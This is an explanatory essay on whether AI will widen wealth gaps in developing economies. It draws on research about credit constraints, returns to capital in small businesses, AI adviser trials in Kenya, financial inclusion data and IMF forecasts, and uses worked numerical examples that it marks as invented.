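A fall in AI share prices narrows the gap only if small investors own as few AI shares at the peak as they did during the rise. Their record in Shanghai and Norway suggests that many buy late, which would leave them with the losses but not the earlier gains. An analyst quoted by Dina described individuals as less sensitive to price than professional investors. That helps companies that are selling shares, and also founders who are selling their own, as Anthropic's founders planned to do with $1.75 billion of theirs.

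## Businesses that cannot borrow

Few people in developing economies will own shares in an AI company, but millions run a small business that could use AI. A tailor who can borrow will buy a new tool whenever it earns more than the interest on the loan. Without credit, the tailor has to pay out of savings, so of two equally good owners, the richer may buy the tool while the poorer goes without. Economists call this limit a credit constraint, and it makes a family's investment depend on its existing wealth.

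### What borrowers pay

*Inequality and Investment* (Banerjee 2004) collects evidence that credit in developing countries works very differently from a textbook market, where everyone borrows and lends at one interest rate and an owner's wealth has no bearing on which investments are worth making. In 1980–81, farmers around Chambhar, a market town in the Pakistani province of Sindh, got most of their credit from about 60 professional moneylenders. The lenders charged 78.5% a year on average, while a bank would have paid the same farmers about 10% on a deposit. Bad debts explain little of the difference, since the typical lender had a default rate of 2% or less. Most of it paid for the work of checking borrowers and making sure they repaid.

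Poorer borrowers paid higher interest rates. In six villages in the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, people with assets of 100,000 rupees or more paid 33% a year and received nearly 60% of all credit. People with assets of 20,000 to 30,000 rupees paid 104% and received 8%.

Credit constraints hold back good businesses with poor owners and keep weak businesses with rich owners running. A farmer in Chambhar with spare cash would gain from a pump that returned 15%, because the bank pays only 10%, while a neighbour without cash would have to turn down a pump that returned 60%. Banerjee adds that the rich can't easily lend to the poor, so some rich people keep putting money into family firms that earn very little.

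### The wealth line

High interest rates alone need not keep a family poor forever, because the family can start small and build up. *Income Distribution and Macroeconomics* (Galor and Zeira, 1988) models an economy where starting small is impossible. People live for two periods. They can do unskilled work in both, or spend the first getting an education and earn a higher wage in the second. Education has a fixed price, and people cannot buy only part of it. They inherit money from their parents, and all have the same ability.

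Borrowers can run away from their debts, so lenders spend money on keeping track of them. If a lender spends *z*, running away costs the borrower β*z*, where β (beta) measures how effective the tracking is. Call the loan *d*, the interest rate the borrower pays *i*, and the rate savers receive *r*. The borrower's interest has to cover the savers' interest and the tracking, and running away must cost at least as much as repaying:

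*d* × *i* = *d* × *r* + *z*

*d* × (1 + *i*) = β*z*

Solving the two equations gives

*i* = (1 + β*r*) ÷ (β − 1)

If savers get 10% and β is 3, borrowers pay 65%. The rate falls towards 10% as tracking becomes more effective.

The fixed price and the expensive loan create a wealth threshold. People who inherit less than this amount would have to borrow so much that the interest would cancel out the gain from education, so they remain unskilled, and so do their children. Galor and Zeira also found a second, higher threshold. Families between the two borrow and get an education, but after paying the interest they leave their children less than they inherited. After a few generations the family is doing unskilled work again. Only families above the higher threshold stay skilled, and in the long run the country consists of rich dynasties and poor ones.

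In Galor and Zeira's model, every family would end up with the same wealth if people could buy education in small amounts or borrow at the same rate that savers receive. Access to foreign money is not enough to prevent the split between rich and poor families. The country in the model can already borrow abroad at a fixed world rate, but only its companies get that rate, because they can't disappear to avoid repaying.

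Banerjee and Newman (1990), in *Occupational Choice and the Process of Development*, applied similar reasoning to running a business. In their model, poor people work for wages, and wealthy people become entrepreneurs who hire and supervise them. These jobs exist only if wealth is unequal enough; otherwise people work for themselves or the economy stagnates. The starting distribution of wealth can determine whether a country develops factories or stays with cottage industry, even if nothing else differs.

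### Two workshops and an AI system

Suppose two equally able furniture makers could each use an AI system that handles design, orders and purchasing. The system costs $10,000, including installation and training, and brings in $13,000 by the end of the year, when it is obsolete. Each workshop can use only one. The bank pays 5% on deposits, and a moneylender charges the Chambhar rate of 78.5%. All the numbers except the moneylender's rate are invented.

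The richer owner has $12,000. She buys the system, puts the other $2,000 in the bank, and has $15,100 at the end of the year, a return of 26%. The poorer owner has $5,000 and would need to borrow the rest. He would owe $8,925 at the end of the year and keep $4,075 of the $13,000. His $5,000 would grow to $5,250 in the bank, so he leaves it there.

Buying the system pays only for an owner whose savings satisfy

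13,000 − 1.785 × (10,000 − savings) > 1.05 × savings

which works out at about $6,600. That is the wealth line. The table shows what happens if both owners also save $500 a year from their ordinary business, and what happens if the poorer owner can't save and has to spend his interest.

| Wealth | Start | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer owner | $12,000 | $23,300 | $36,500 | $57,300 |
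| Poorer owner, saves $500 a year | $5,000 | $7,400 | $14,900 | $31,100 |
| Poorer owner, saves nothing | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

With savings, the poorer owner crosses the line in the third year. The richer owner is 2.4 times as rich as he is at the start, 3.2 times after three years and 1.8 times after ten. The ratio then falls because a second system would be useless to her, so her extra money earns only 5%. In dollars, the gap still grows from $7,000 to $26,000. Without savings, he never crosses the line, and after ten years she is more than eleven times as rich.

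The line also depends heavily on the system's price. If the system cost $9,000 and still brought in $13,000, the line would fall to about $4,200 and the poorer owner could buy at once. Below about $7,300 there would be no line, because the system would earn more than the moneylender charges and even an owner without savings could afford to borrow the full price.

### Saving instead of borrowing

When a poorer owner saves to fund the business, economists call it self-financing. *Productivity Losses from Financial Frictions* (Moll, 2014) examines how far self-financing can make up for missing credit. In its model, entrepreneurs differ in wealth and in the quality of their ideas, and each can borrow only against what they own. A poor entrepreneur with a good idea earns a high return on a small amount of capital, reinvests the profit and expands the business.

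Whether owners who cannot borrow can build up the capital they need depends on how long they stay productive. If an owner is productive for decades, he has time to save enough, and the economy loses little output in the long run, though getting there is slow. If owners stay productive for only a few years, they are still short of capital when that ends, and much of the country's capital stays with people who use it badly.

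Moll's model leaves out fixed costs, such as the price of a necessary machine. He points out that an owner who has far less than that price might not even try to save for it, so his estimates of the damage from credit constraints are a lower bound. In the example of the two furniture makers, the outcome also depends on whether the poorer one can save.

Economists disagree about how much credit constraints matter for whole economies. Moll's work and a similar study by Midrigan and Xu suggest modest losses in the long run. VoxChina's *When Do Financial Frictions Matter for Misallocation?* describes research on Chinese firms that found much larger effects when other obstacles also keep capital from the firms that would use it best. Self-financing may therefore work less well in countries where these other obstacles are greatest.

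How long an advantage lasts matters especially for AI. If each new model makes the previous year's system obsolete, a system will lose its value before an owner who needs five years to save for it can buy it. But falling prices may reduce the wealth needed to buy a system faster than the owner's savings grow.

Self-financing also doesn't necessarily make wealth more equal. Able owners who start poor catch up with owners who started rich, but the gap between them and everyone else grows. Moll cites an argument that self-financing helps explain why entrepreneurs own so much wealth.

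### What a small business earns on extra money

The most direct evidence that poor owners can earn high returns comes from an experiment in southern Sri Lanka. In *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (2008), De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff followed 408 tiny businesses, such as grocery shops, dressmakers and bicycle repairers, from 2005 to 2007. None had paid employees, and the typical business had equipment and stock worth about $180. They gave randomly chosen owners grants of either $100 or $200. Half the grants were in cash and half were in equipment or stock that the owner picked. The smaller grant was worth about three months' profit.

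The grants raised monthly profits by 4.6% to 5.3% of the extra capital, depending on how the researchers valued the owners' time. That is about 60% a year, compared with interest of 12–20% after inflation on a loan from a bank or microfinance lender. Returns were higher for owners in households with fewer assets and for owners with more schooling or a better memory for numbers, but not for cautious owners or those with uncertain sales. De Mel and colleagues concluded that the businesses lacked credit rather than insurance, and 93% of the owners said that lack of finance held them back.

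High returns at such a small scale are evidence against a wealth line among existing businesses, because a little extra money would earn almost nothing if there were one. The experiment can't show whether a line stops people from starting a business, since every participant already had one.

The average also includes businesses that would not have gained from a loan. De Mel and colleagues estimated that just over 20% of male owners and about 60% of female owners would earn less than the market interest rate. They found no positive return for businesses owned by women. *Household Matters* (Bernhardt, Field and colleagues, 2019) later offered an explanation, using data from experiments in India, Sri Lanka and Ghana. Women who received money often invested it in their husband's business, so their own profits didn't rise, but household income grew by about as much as when a man received the money.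 An earlier version of the paper (2017) found large increases in profits where the woman ran the household's only business. The gender gap in the original result therefore mostly reflects which business the researchers measured.

Some of the gains in Sri Lanka also came at the expense of neighbouring businesses. Businesses earned less when others in the same trade within 500 metres had received a grant. The typical owner made 80% of sales to customers within a kilometre, so a grocer who stocks more rice may take customers from the grocer down the road. A shop that starts using AI could take customers from its neighbours in the same way.

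An owner who earned 5% a month and reinvested everything would have ten times as much capital after about four years, or after almost eight if they needed half the profit to live on. Growth would probably be slower in practice, because returns fall as a business grows. De Mel and colleagues cite estimates for Mexico of around 15% a month for businesses with less than $200 invested, and 40–60% a year for those with more than $500.

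### Households that caught up, and borrowers who did not

Over longer periods, some poor households have caught up. Pawasutipaisit and Townsend, in *Wealth Accumulation and Factors Accounting for Success*, reconstructed the accounts of Thai households and found that wealth inequality fell over time. Many families rose out of poverty, mostly through their own savings rather than gifts or money from relatives. Differences in the return on assets mattered more than differences in the savings rate. Households that started with less wealth tended to earn higher returns, as did those with more education, a younger head and more debt relative to their assets.

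In Norway and the United States, by contrast, richer people earn more on each dollar. The likely reason is that Norwegians mostly earn returns on houses, deposits and shares, while the Thai families put money into businesses that were short of it. Part of the Thai result may be measurement error, because a household that underreports its assets appears both poorer and more profitable than it is. But returns were persistent, and the families whose returns stayed high saved more and invested the money in their own businesses, as Moll's theory predicts.

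Offering loans to everyone has not produced the same results. In 2006 and 2007 the microfinance lender Spandana opened branches in 52 randomly chosen neighbourhoods of Hyderabad, India, and entered another 52 from 2008. Its loans were worth around $200–250. *Do Credit Constraints Limit Entrepreneurship?* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of residents six years after the first branches opened. By then, the state government had shut down microfinance for about two years.

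Earlier access helped people who had a business before Spandana arrived. Their business assets were 35–40% larger than those of similar owners in the other neighbourhoods, and their revenue was more than twice as high, although profits rose clearly only for the most profitable third. People without an earlier business gained almost nothing, and the few businesses they started remained small.

Older businesses might have done better simply because they had more experience. Since branches opened at different times, Banerjee and colleagues could test this by comparing businesses that had started in the same months, some just before their local branch opened and others just after. Those that had started before the branch opened gained more, which suggests that cheap loans attracted people with less talent or ambition for business.

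Banerjee and colleagues explain the results with a model in which a better technology has a fixed cost and only the more ambitious owners can use it. A small loan helps these owners afford it sooner, and their advantage then grows by itself. This supports the idea of a wealth line, but only for a minority of owners. For everyone else, the limit is the size of the business they want or can manage, which credit would not change.

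The gains also took time to appear. The established owners' business assets were not clearly larger than the comparison group's after about two or four years, but they were after six. Most experiments with AI have lasted months, so they might miss such effects.

### Whether AI is expensive for a small business

A small business could buy a $10,000 AI system, but most would begin with a chatbot on a phone. Because that costs little or nothing, owners should not need a minimum level of wealth to start. Generative AI might then weaken credit constraints by replacing services that owners used to pay for, such as bookkeeping or programming.

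Evidence from China fits this idea. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, compared small areas of the country before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Areas with more AI skills had a sharp rise in new firms, which the researchers estimate made up 6% of all firms founded nationwide. The whole increase came from small firms, and many founders were starting their first business. The new firms had less capital and fewer founders than earlier ones.

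But the effect was strongest where firms needed little outside finance. AI seems to have done less to help people start businesses that needed a workshop, vehicles or stock. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that AI led to many more ventures with a single founder, but the most successful ventures still mostly had a team.

Even cheap AI tools can be expensive for very small businesses. A $20 monthly subscription would have taken more than half of the Sri Lankan owners' profit, which was around $33 a month in 2005. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are still offline and that less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries.

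The subscription may also be the smallest part of the cost. *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* distinguishes between AI that finds information and AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. The first kind works over a phone, but the second can manage a shop's stock only if the shop has digital records, reliable electricity and someone able to check the results. Putting these in place takes money and time before the AI earns anything, which is a fixed cost in Galor and Zeira's sense.

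### AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

The best-known experiment on AI for small businesses in a developing country tested a low-cost form of the technology. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan business owners and gave half of them, chosen at random, a WhatsApp contact that connected them to OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a Kenyan business adviser. According to their article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI before.

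On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses were doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while owners who were already doing well may have gained more than 15%. If one owner earned $100 a month and another $200, changes of that size would leave them with $90 and $230, raising the ratio between their earnings from 2 to about 2.6.

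Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different suggestions. Otis and colleagues think that weaker owners lacked either the judgment to tell good advice from bad or the resources to act on the good advice. A lack of resources would amount to a credit constraint. A stall holder who can't afford more stock may pick a suggestion that needs no upfront spending, such as cutting prices. The trial sorted owners by past performance, not by savings, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to money.

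Inside companies, AI usually helps the weakest workers most. J-PAL's *AI for social good* reviews studies of AI use by consultants at Boston Consulting Group and customer support agents in the Philippines and the United States. Consultants who had been below average improved more than the others. An employee gets a defined task, and colleagues or customers soon notice a bad answer, but a shop owner has to decide which problem to work on and may not find out for months that the AI's advice was wrong.

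The advice can also be poor. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) studied workers at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria who used AI regularly. The workers encountered mistakes about local places and markets, bad translations into local languages, and tools that didn't understand their accents. Someone who knows the local market well can correct such mistakes, which would again favour the stronger owners.

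A newer trial, *Mapping AI into Production*, found large gains from AI among very different businesses, 515 fast-growing startups. Researchers showed a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Startups in that group found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. The largest gains in revenue and investment were at the 90th percentile and above.

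The firms in that trial wanted 39.5% less outside capital than the comparison group, a promising result for businesses that can't borrow. But the trial registration that seems to match it, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, measures demand for capital by how much investment founders expect. The figure therefore reflects founders' plans, which may change as their companies grow. AI can also replace a hired programmer at a software startup much more easily than it can replace a grocer's stock.

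Three more trials of AI tools for businesses in poorer countries have no published results yet. Anderson et al. (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, have given half of 332 business owners in Kampala an AI mentor and will follow them until the end of 2027. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* registers a similar trial with unregistered businesses, and *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) covers one in Tanzania that combines AI with voice-based training.

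### When AI widens the gap between owners

AI is most likely to widen the gap between owners who can borrow and those who can't when using it well requires a large upfront payment and the profit from early use doesn't last. In the furniture example, suppose many workshops buy the system and competition cuts what it brings in from $13,000 to $12,000 a year. The wealth an owner needs to buy the system then rises from $6,600 to about $8,000. The poorer owner, who has $7,400 after three years, has to wait another year. He then earns 20% on the system, instead of the 30% that owners who could pay at the beginning earned in the early years.

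Early users of AI may also take customers from businesses that have not adopted it, as some grant recipients did from their competitors in Sri Lanka. If the poorer owner loses enough sales that he can't save the $500, he needs six years to reach the threshold if he leaves his interest in the bank, and he never reaches it if he has to live on that interest. An owner who can't borrow has to save from the profits of his old way of working, and competitors using AI can eliminate those profits before he has saved enough to change.

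Where a phone is enough to use AI, an owner's judgment matters much more than their wealth. The Sri Lankan results show that some able owners are poor, so cheap AI could help them overtake richer but less capable competitors. That would widen the gap between good and bad owners while narrowing the gap between owners with rich and poor parents. Better models might also help weaker owners. The Kenyan adviser was a 2023 model that only gave suggestions. A system that carried out the work itself would leave fewer decisions to the owner, but its bad decisions would do more damage.

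Free advice can tighten a credit constraint. In Sri Lanka, an additional year of schooling raised the monthly return on a $100 grant by about 1.6 percentage points. If good AI advice had a similar effect, an able owner would want a bigger business and need more money to build it. Her income would rise, but so would the amount she lost by being unable to borrow. A competitor with savings or a bank loan could act on the same advice at once, so equal access to AI could still widen the gap between them in a trade that needs stock and equipment.

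## Who owns the assets that gain, and in which country

A shopkeeper who cannot borrow could still profit from AI by owning a few shares in the companies that sell it, but few shopkeepers in developing economies own such shares. Most now have an account, but money in an ordinary account earns only the interest the bank pays, if any, while AI raises the return on company shares.

### Accounts, savings and pensions

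The Global Findex is a World Bank survey of how people save, borrow and pay. Its latest round covered about 145,000 adults in 141 economies in 2024. According to *The Global Findex 2025*, 79% of the world's adults have an account, and 40% of adults in developing economies saved money in an account in 2024, 16 percentage points more than in 2021. The table gives figures for four countries from the World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025).

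| Percentage of adults, 2024 | India | Brazil | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have an account of any kind | 89.0 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 63.3 |
| Have an account at a bank or similar institution | 88.7 | 85.6 | 45.4 | 59.7 |
| Saved money in any way in the past year | 38.6 | 46.7 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| Saved money in an account | 27.0 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 43.4 |
| Received a private-sector wage into an account | 12.0 | 24.9 | 21.3 | 15.0 |
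| Could cover more than two months' expenses if they lost their income | 22.0 | 40.9 | 46.6 | 41.0 |

Almost all adults in India have a bank account, including 86% of those in the poorest 40% of households, but only 27% of adults saved money in one. Nigerians are much less likely than Indians to have an account but almost twice as likely to save. Many of them save outside the banks, and 28% used a savings club or gave money to someone outside the family to keep. In Kenya, 87.5% of adults have mobile money accounts, about twice as many as have bank accounts, and they use them mainly to hold and send money.

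None of these figures counts shares, investment funds or pensions, but two of them suggest that few people can have much of any. A funded pension usually starts with an employer who deducts contributions from pay, and only 12% of Indian adults received a private-sector wage into an account. Others have pensions through government jobs or their own saving, but workplace pensions can hardly cover most adults when so few have a formal employer. A family that would run out of money within two months of losing its income, as in the table's last row, may have to sell its shares in a crash.

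In 2011, 6.3 million people had accounts at India's larger share depository, well under 1% of the country's adults. The number has grown greatly since, helped by cheap trading apps. But even if one Indian adult in ten now owned shares, there would be about 108 million shareholders and 970 million adults who owned none.

Most people in the United States owned some shares in 2022, but ownership is extremely concentrated. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of people owned none, and they put the Gini coefficient of share ownership at well over 0.9. The Gini would be exactly 0.9 if one person in ten owned all the shares in equal amounts and everyone else owned none.

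The exposure share of ordinary households depends on how much they own as well as how many of them own assets. Suppose that, among the poorer 90% of a country, shareholders own a quarter of the group's wealth and keep a tenth of their wealth in shares, and that AI raises the profits of a fifth of the companies they own shares in. The group's exposure share is then 25% × 10% × 20%, or 0.5%. If shareholders instead own 80% of the group's wealth, keep 30% of their wealth in shares, and half of their companies gain from AI, the exposure share is 12%. A 5-point rise in the return on AI-exposed assets would add 0.025 points a year to the growth of the group's wealth in the first case and 0.6 points in the second. These numbers are invented, but the first case is probably close to the situation in many middle-income countries, and its exposure share is lower than the 2% assumed for ordinary households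 in the invented offshore economy.

### Land, gold and family firms

In much of Asia and Africa, families without shares may still own a house, land, animals or gold jewellery. These assets have been sensible choices where inflation is high and banks are far away, but their link to AI profits is weak. The milk a family gets from a cow does not depend on how well AI companies do, and gold pays no income.

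Housing is the largest of these assets for many families, in rich countries too. It makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider an ordinary house an almost uniquely bad way to profit from automation. Its value comes partly from the building, which wears out, and partly from being near other people, which they expect to matter less. Land might become more valuable if solar panels and robot factories filled the countryside, but Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house still buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

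This argument concerns a fully automated economy and may not hold before then. Cities in poorer countries are still growing, and a plot on the edge of Nairobi can multiply in value for reasons unrelated to AI. Land also captures part of any gain that stays in the country. If AI makes some residents of a city richer, they will bid up rents, and the increase will go to landowners, even those who own no shares. The landed rich are therefore somewhat more exposed to AI income than the hypothetical landed economy suggests, but only to the part that residents receive.

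The very rich in developing economies often own companies, and a family that controls a bank, an insurer or a supermarket chain can gain from AI just by using it in the business. Some also keep money abroad and may have a wider choice of investments than a well-paid American. Trammell and Patel point out that the sultan of Oman can buy directly into a private AI company such as xAI, while an American saving through an ordinary retirement account cannot.

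### One dollar of profit

Suppose a bank in Nairobi uses an AI service to answer customers' questions and process loan forms. It buys the service from a Kenyan reseller, which gets it from an American model company. The model company rents computing power from a cloud provider, which buys chips and servers from hardware makers. The figures below are invented and scaled so that the whole chain earns one dollar of profit.

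| Step | Money in | Paid to the next step | Own costs | Profit | Whose wealth rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $1.60 in wages saved | $1.20 | – | $0.40 | The bank's owners, Kenyan or foreign |
| Reseller | $1.20 | $1.05 | $0.10 | $0.05 | A Kenyan founder |
| Model company | $1.05 | $0.70 | $0.15 | $0.20 | Founders, staff and private investors |
| Cloud provider | $0.70 | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 | Shareholders, mostly in rich countries |
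| Hardware makers | $0.30 | – | $0.15 | $0.15 | Shareholders in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere |

If a Kenyan family owns the bank, residents get 45 cents of the dollar and foreigners get 55. If a foreign group owns it, residents get only the reseller's 5 cents. If banks compete hard enough to pass on the savings in lower fees, the bank's 40 cents goes to its customers and doesn't raise the value of any business.

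For each dollar of profit, the clerks lose $1.60 in wages. If the bank is locally owned, Kenyans get back 55 cents of that, including 10 cents in pay for the reseller's staff, and the other $1.05 leaves the country. Kenya breaks even only if the clerks find other work at about two thirds of their old pay. If they find equally good jobs, the country gains 55 cents, most of it going to the owners of the bank and the reseller.

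The steps abroad are less separate than the table suggests. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026), by the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes circular deals in which the large cloud companies invest in model developers, which then buy computing capacity from them. If the cloud provider in the example owned a quarter of the model company, its shareholders would collect 25 cents instead of 20. Even if a developer spends everything it earns on computing and reports no profit, its owners can become richer if investors expect profits later and bid up the price of the company.

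Lenders also receive part of the returns. Georgieva writes that cloud companies' share of investment-grade bond issuance (borrowing by companies with good credit ratings) rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. A pension fund in a developing country that buys these bonds helps pay for the data centres and earns a fixed rate of interest. It does not share in the profit if AI does better than expected, but it could lose money if the borrower fails.

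National accounts show only some of this. When a Kenyan company pays for a foreign AI service, statisticians record an import, as they would for any other computer service. They record income paid to foreign owners only when a foreign-owned business in Kenya earns a profit. With a Kenyan-owned bank, this recorded income would not rise at all, although foreign shareholders collect 55 cents of every dollar. With a foreign-owned bank, it would rise by 40 cents, although foreigners collect 95. The World Inequality Lab's estimate of the yearly flow from poorer to richer countries also leaves out subscriptions to AI services, because it covers income on debts and investments.

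### Two kinds of stock market

Taiwan and South Korea are at the other end of this chain. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory that goes with them. All three are listed on their home stock exchanges. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026), as summarised by the Indian news agency IANS in *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026), forecasts that Taiwan's economy will grow by 10.7% in 2026, after 8.8% in 2025, and South Korea's by 3.3%, after 1.1%. The two supply 62% of the net trade in computing hardware for AI. The United States and China accounted for more than three quarters of net imports in 2025.

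According to the IMF, this trade has grown mostly through higher prices and less through higher volumes. That probably affects who gains, because a factory that ships twice as many chips needs more workers, while one that charges twice as much for the same chips makes a much larger profit with the same wage bill.

Taiwanese and Korean households are well placed to share in that profit, at least compared with those in Kenya or India. Both economies are high-income, and 97% of Korean adults have an account. A Taiwanese saver who buys a fund that tracks the local market automatically puts a large share of the money into TSMC. But foreign funds also own much of TSMC and Samsung, so part of the gain leaves these countries too. GDP figures are an even poorer guide to ownership elsewhere in the region. The IMF expects Vietnam to grow by 8.4% in 2026 and Malaysia by 5.2%, and expects several Southeast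 Asian economies to benefit from data centres and the upturn in technology. Foreign companies, including Samsung, own many of Vietnam's electronics factories, and the factories' profits count towards Vietnam's GDP before going to shareholders abroad.

In India, by contrast, several of the largest listed companies, such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, sell the work of programmers and support staff to foreign clients. If AI does more of that work, the clients will want to pay less. An Indian who saves through a local fund therefore owns some companies that AI threatens and very few that sell AI, although she may save in the same way as a Taiwanese saver. Most investors everywhere prefer shares from their own country, so which companies happen to be listed there has a large effect on how AI changes their wealth.

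Falling share prices could make wealth in India more equal. Suppose the richest tenth of Indians hold 10% of their wealth in software exporters, a deliberately high figure, and everyone else holds 1%. If these shares lose 30% of their value, the richest tenth lose 3% of their wealth and everyone else loses 0.3%. The richest tenth's share of the country's wealth falls from 65% to about 64.4%, but the country as a whole is poorer and its software engineers may be out of work.

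India's national figures show little sign of such a loss so far. The IMF attributes the country's growth to strong domestic demand and robust services, and does not count it among the energy-importing emerging economies whose medium-term prospects have worsened. There are earlier signs in hiring. Georgieva cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific that found employers' demand for workers had fallen about 10% in occupations highly exposed to AI, even as demand grew for people who can use it.

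Trade statistics can miss the risk entirely. The Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* scores countries by how exposed their export industries are to AI. Richer countries score higher, though China scores much higher than Kazakhstan, which has a similar income. The scores cover only goods, so they leave out India's software exports.

Some stock markets let investors gain from AI companies abroad through shares listed at home. Naspers, one of the largest companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange, owes much of its value to a stake in Tencent, a Chinese technology company that develops its own AI models. A South African worker with a pension fund may therefore own a small piece of China's AI industry. South Africa has a deep market, so its pension savers can gain in this way, but the many people there without a formal job cannot.

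### The IMF's warning

The IMF calls the result a "split global economy". Countries that sell AI hardware or attract data centres have some protection from the energy shock caused by the war in the Middle East, but energy importers with little connection to the technology industry have none. Many low-income countries are in the second group, and the IMF sees a growing risk that recent shocks will widen income gaps both between and within countries. The number of economies that account for 95% of world growth has fallen from 54 in April to 32, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The IMF cut its growth forecasts for about 47% of economies, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

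AI is only partly responsible for these numbers. Oil prices in 2026 are about 41% higher than in 2025, and that alone would have hurt most of the countries at the bottom. The IMF also measures where output is growing, not where the owners live. Georgieva came closer to the question of ownership in August, when she said the AI investment boom was concentrated in the United States, where it was raising company profits, and that other countries were sharing in the gains by exporting hardware (Financial News, 2026). In early October she warned that the boom could widen global inequality by leaving some nations behind (The Jakarta Post, *AI 'widening economic inequality', IMF boss warns*, 2026). A country that neither exports hardware nor owns shares in the American companies has no obvious way to share in these gains.

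Owners can also lose money. On 13 October, the day the IMF published its forecasts, investors sold off AI shares across Asia, and South Korea's main share index closed 5.5% lower. Georgieva warns that, in a severe case, a market fall could spread through the indebted and interconnected AI industry and then around the world, because investors in many countries hold AI assets. Countries with few such assets would avoid the direct losses, but they would still suffer if world trade shrank or foreign lenders withdrew.

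### When most of the profit leaves

The Nairobi bank example can be scaled up to a whole country. Suppose national income is $100 billion a year, household wealth is $400 billion and the richest tenth own 60% of that wealth. AI use in the country creates $1 billion of profit a year. If it is divided as in the table, foreign shareholders receive $550 million and local owners $450 million.

Even if all of the local profit goes to the richest tenth and they reinvest every dollar, their share of wealth rises only from 60% to about 60.4% in ten years. If foreigners own the banks and other large users of AI, local owners get $50 million and the richest tenth's share hardly changes. In both cases the largest flow is the money going abroad, and a survey of household wealth would show almost no change.

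Suppose that the richest 1%, who own a quarter of the country's wealth, keep a tenth of their fortunes, or $10 billion, in foreign AI shares. If AI raises the return on these shares by 5 points, they earn an extra $500 million a year, nearly as much as foreigners earn from the country's use of AI. The country as a whole roughly breaks even on AI profits, but the clerks and customers who pay for AI are not the investors who profit from it. After ten years the richest 1% own about 25.9% of the country's wealth, up from 25%, and all of that increase comes from companies abroad. A rich family with the same shares in a country that uses no AI would gain just as much, because the shares entitle it to part of the profit that AI companies earn worldwide.

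Foreign wealth is also the most likely to be missing from statistics. Rich families may hold it through companies or trusts in other countries, and some do not declare it to the tax office. If recorded wealth is $400 billion and the top tenth have another $40 billion hidden abroad, their true share is 63.6%, not the recorded 60%. If AI then makes the hidden money grow 5% a year faster than everything else for ten years, the true share rises to 65.6% while the recorded share stays at 60%.

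A country can send most of its AI profit abroad and still become more unequal, because a minority of its residents own foreign assets. In a poor country whose elite keeps its money in land and local business, AI would mainly transfer income to foreigners. If the elite has long kept money in London, Dubai or Miami, part of that income would return to a small number of families.

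## Whether deeper or wider finance slows concentration

Ordinary families could share in the gains from AI if they had access to banks, investment funds and stock markets. But the rich usually get access first, so the spread of finance can widen the gap between rich and poor families for decades before it helps the poor ones.

### The cost of joining

Greenwood and Jovanovic (1990) built the best-known model of this process in *Financial Development, Growth, and the Distribution of Income*. People can put their wealth into a safe activity, such as farming, or into a riskier business that pays more on average. A bank improves their return by pooling many people's investments, so each member loses little from their own bad luck, and by finding out in advance whether risky businesses will do well that year. Joining costs a fixed sum, so it is worthwhile only for families above a certain wealth.

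Townsend and Ueda, in *Financial Deepening, Inequality, and Growth*, express the two options as

outsider's wealth next year = savings × [φ(θ + ε) + (1 − φ)δ]

member's wealth next year = savings × γ × (the larger of θ and δ)

Here δ (delta) is the safe return, θ (theta) is the return that all risky businesses share that year, ε (epsilon) is the owner's own luck, and φ (phi) is the fraction of savings that an outsider puts at risk. The bank's running charge makes γ (gamma) slightly less than one. Returns include the original money, so a 4% return is written as 1.04.

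Suppose good and bad years are equally common, risky businesses gain 20% in good years and lose 10% in bad ones, and the safe activity always earns 4%. An outsider who takes the risk earns 5% on average, though individual returns vary with luck. The bank invests in businesses in good years and in the safe activity in bad ones, so its members average 12%, or about 10% after a 2% charge.

The next example uses invented numbers to follow two families over time, leaving out luck. Joining costs $1,500 and pays off once a family has $10,000. Members' wealth grows by 6% a year and outsiders' by 3%.

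| | Richer family | Poorer family | Wealth ratio | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bank opens | $20,000 | $5,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Richer family joins | $18,500 | $5,000 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| After 12 years | $37,200 | $7,100 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| After 24 years | $74,900 | $10,200 | 7.4 | 14.7 |
| Poorer family joins | $74,900 | $8,700 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| After 40 years | $190,300 | $22,000 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

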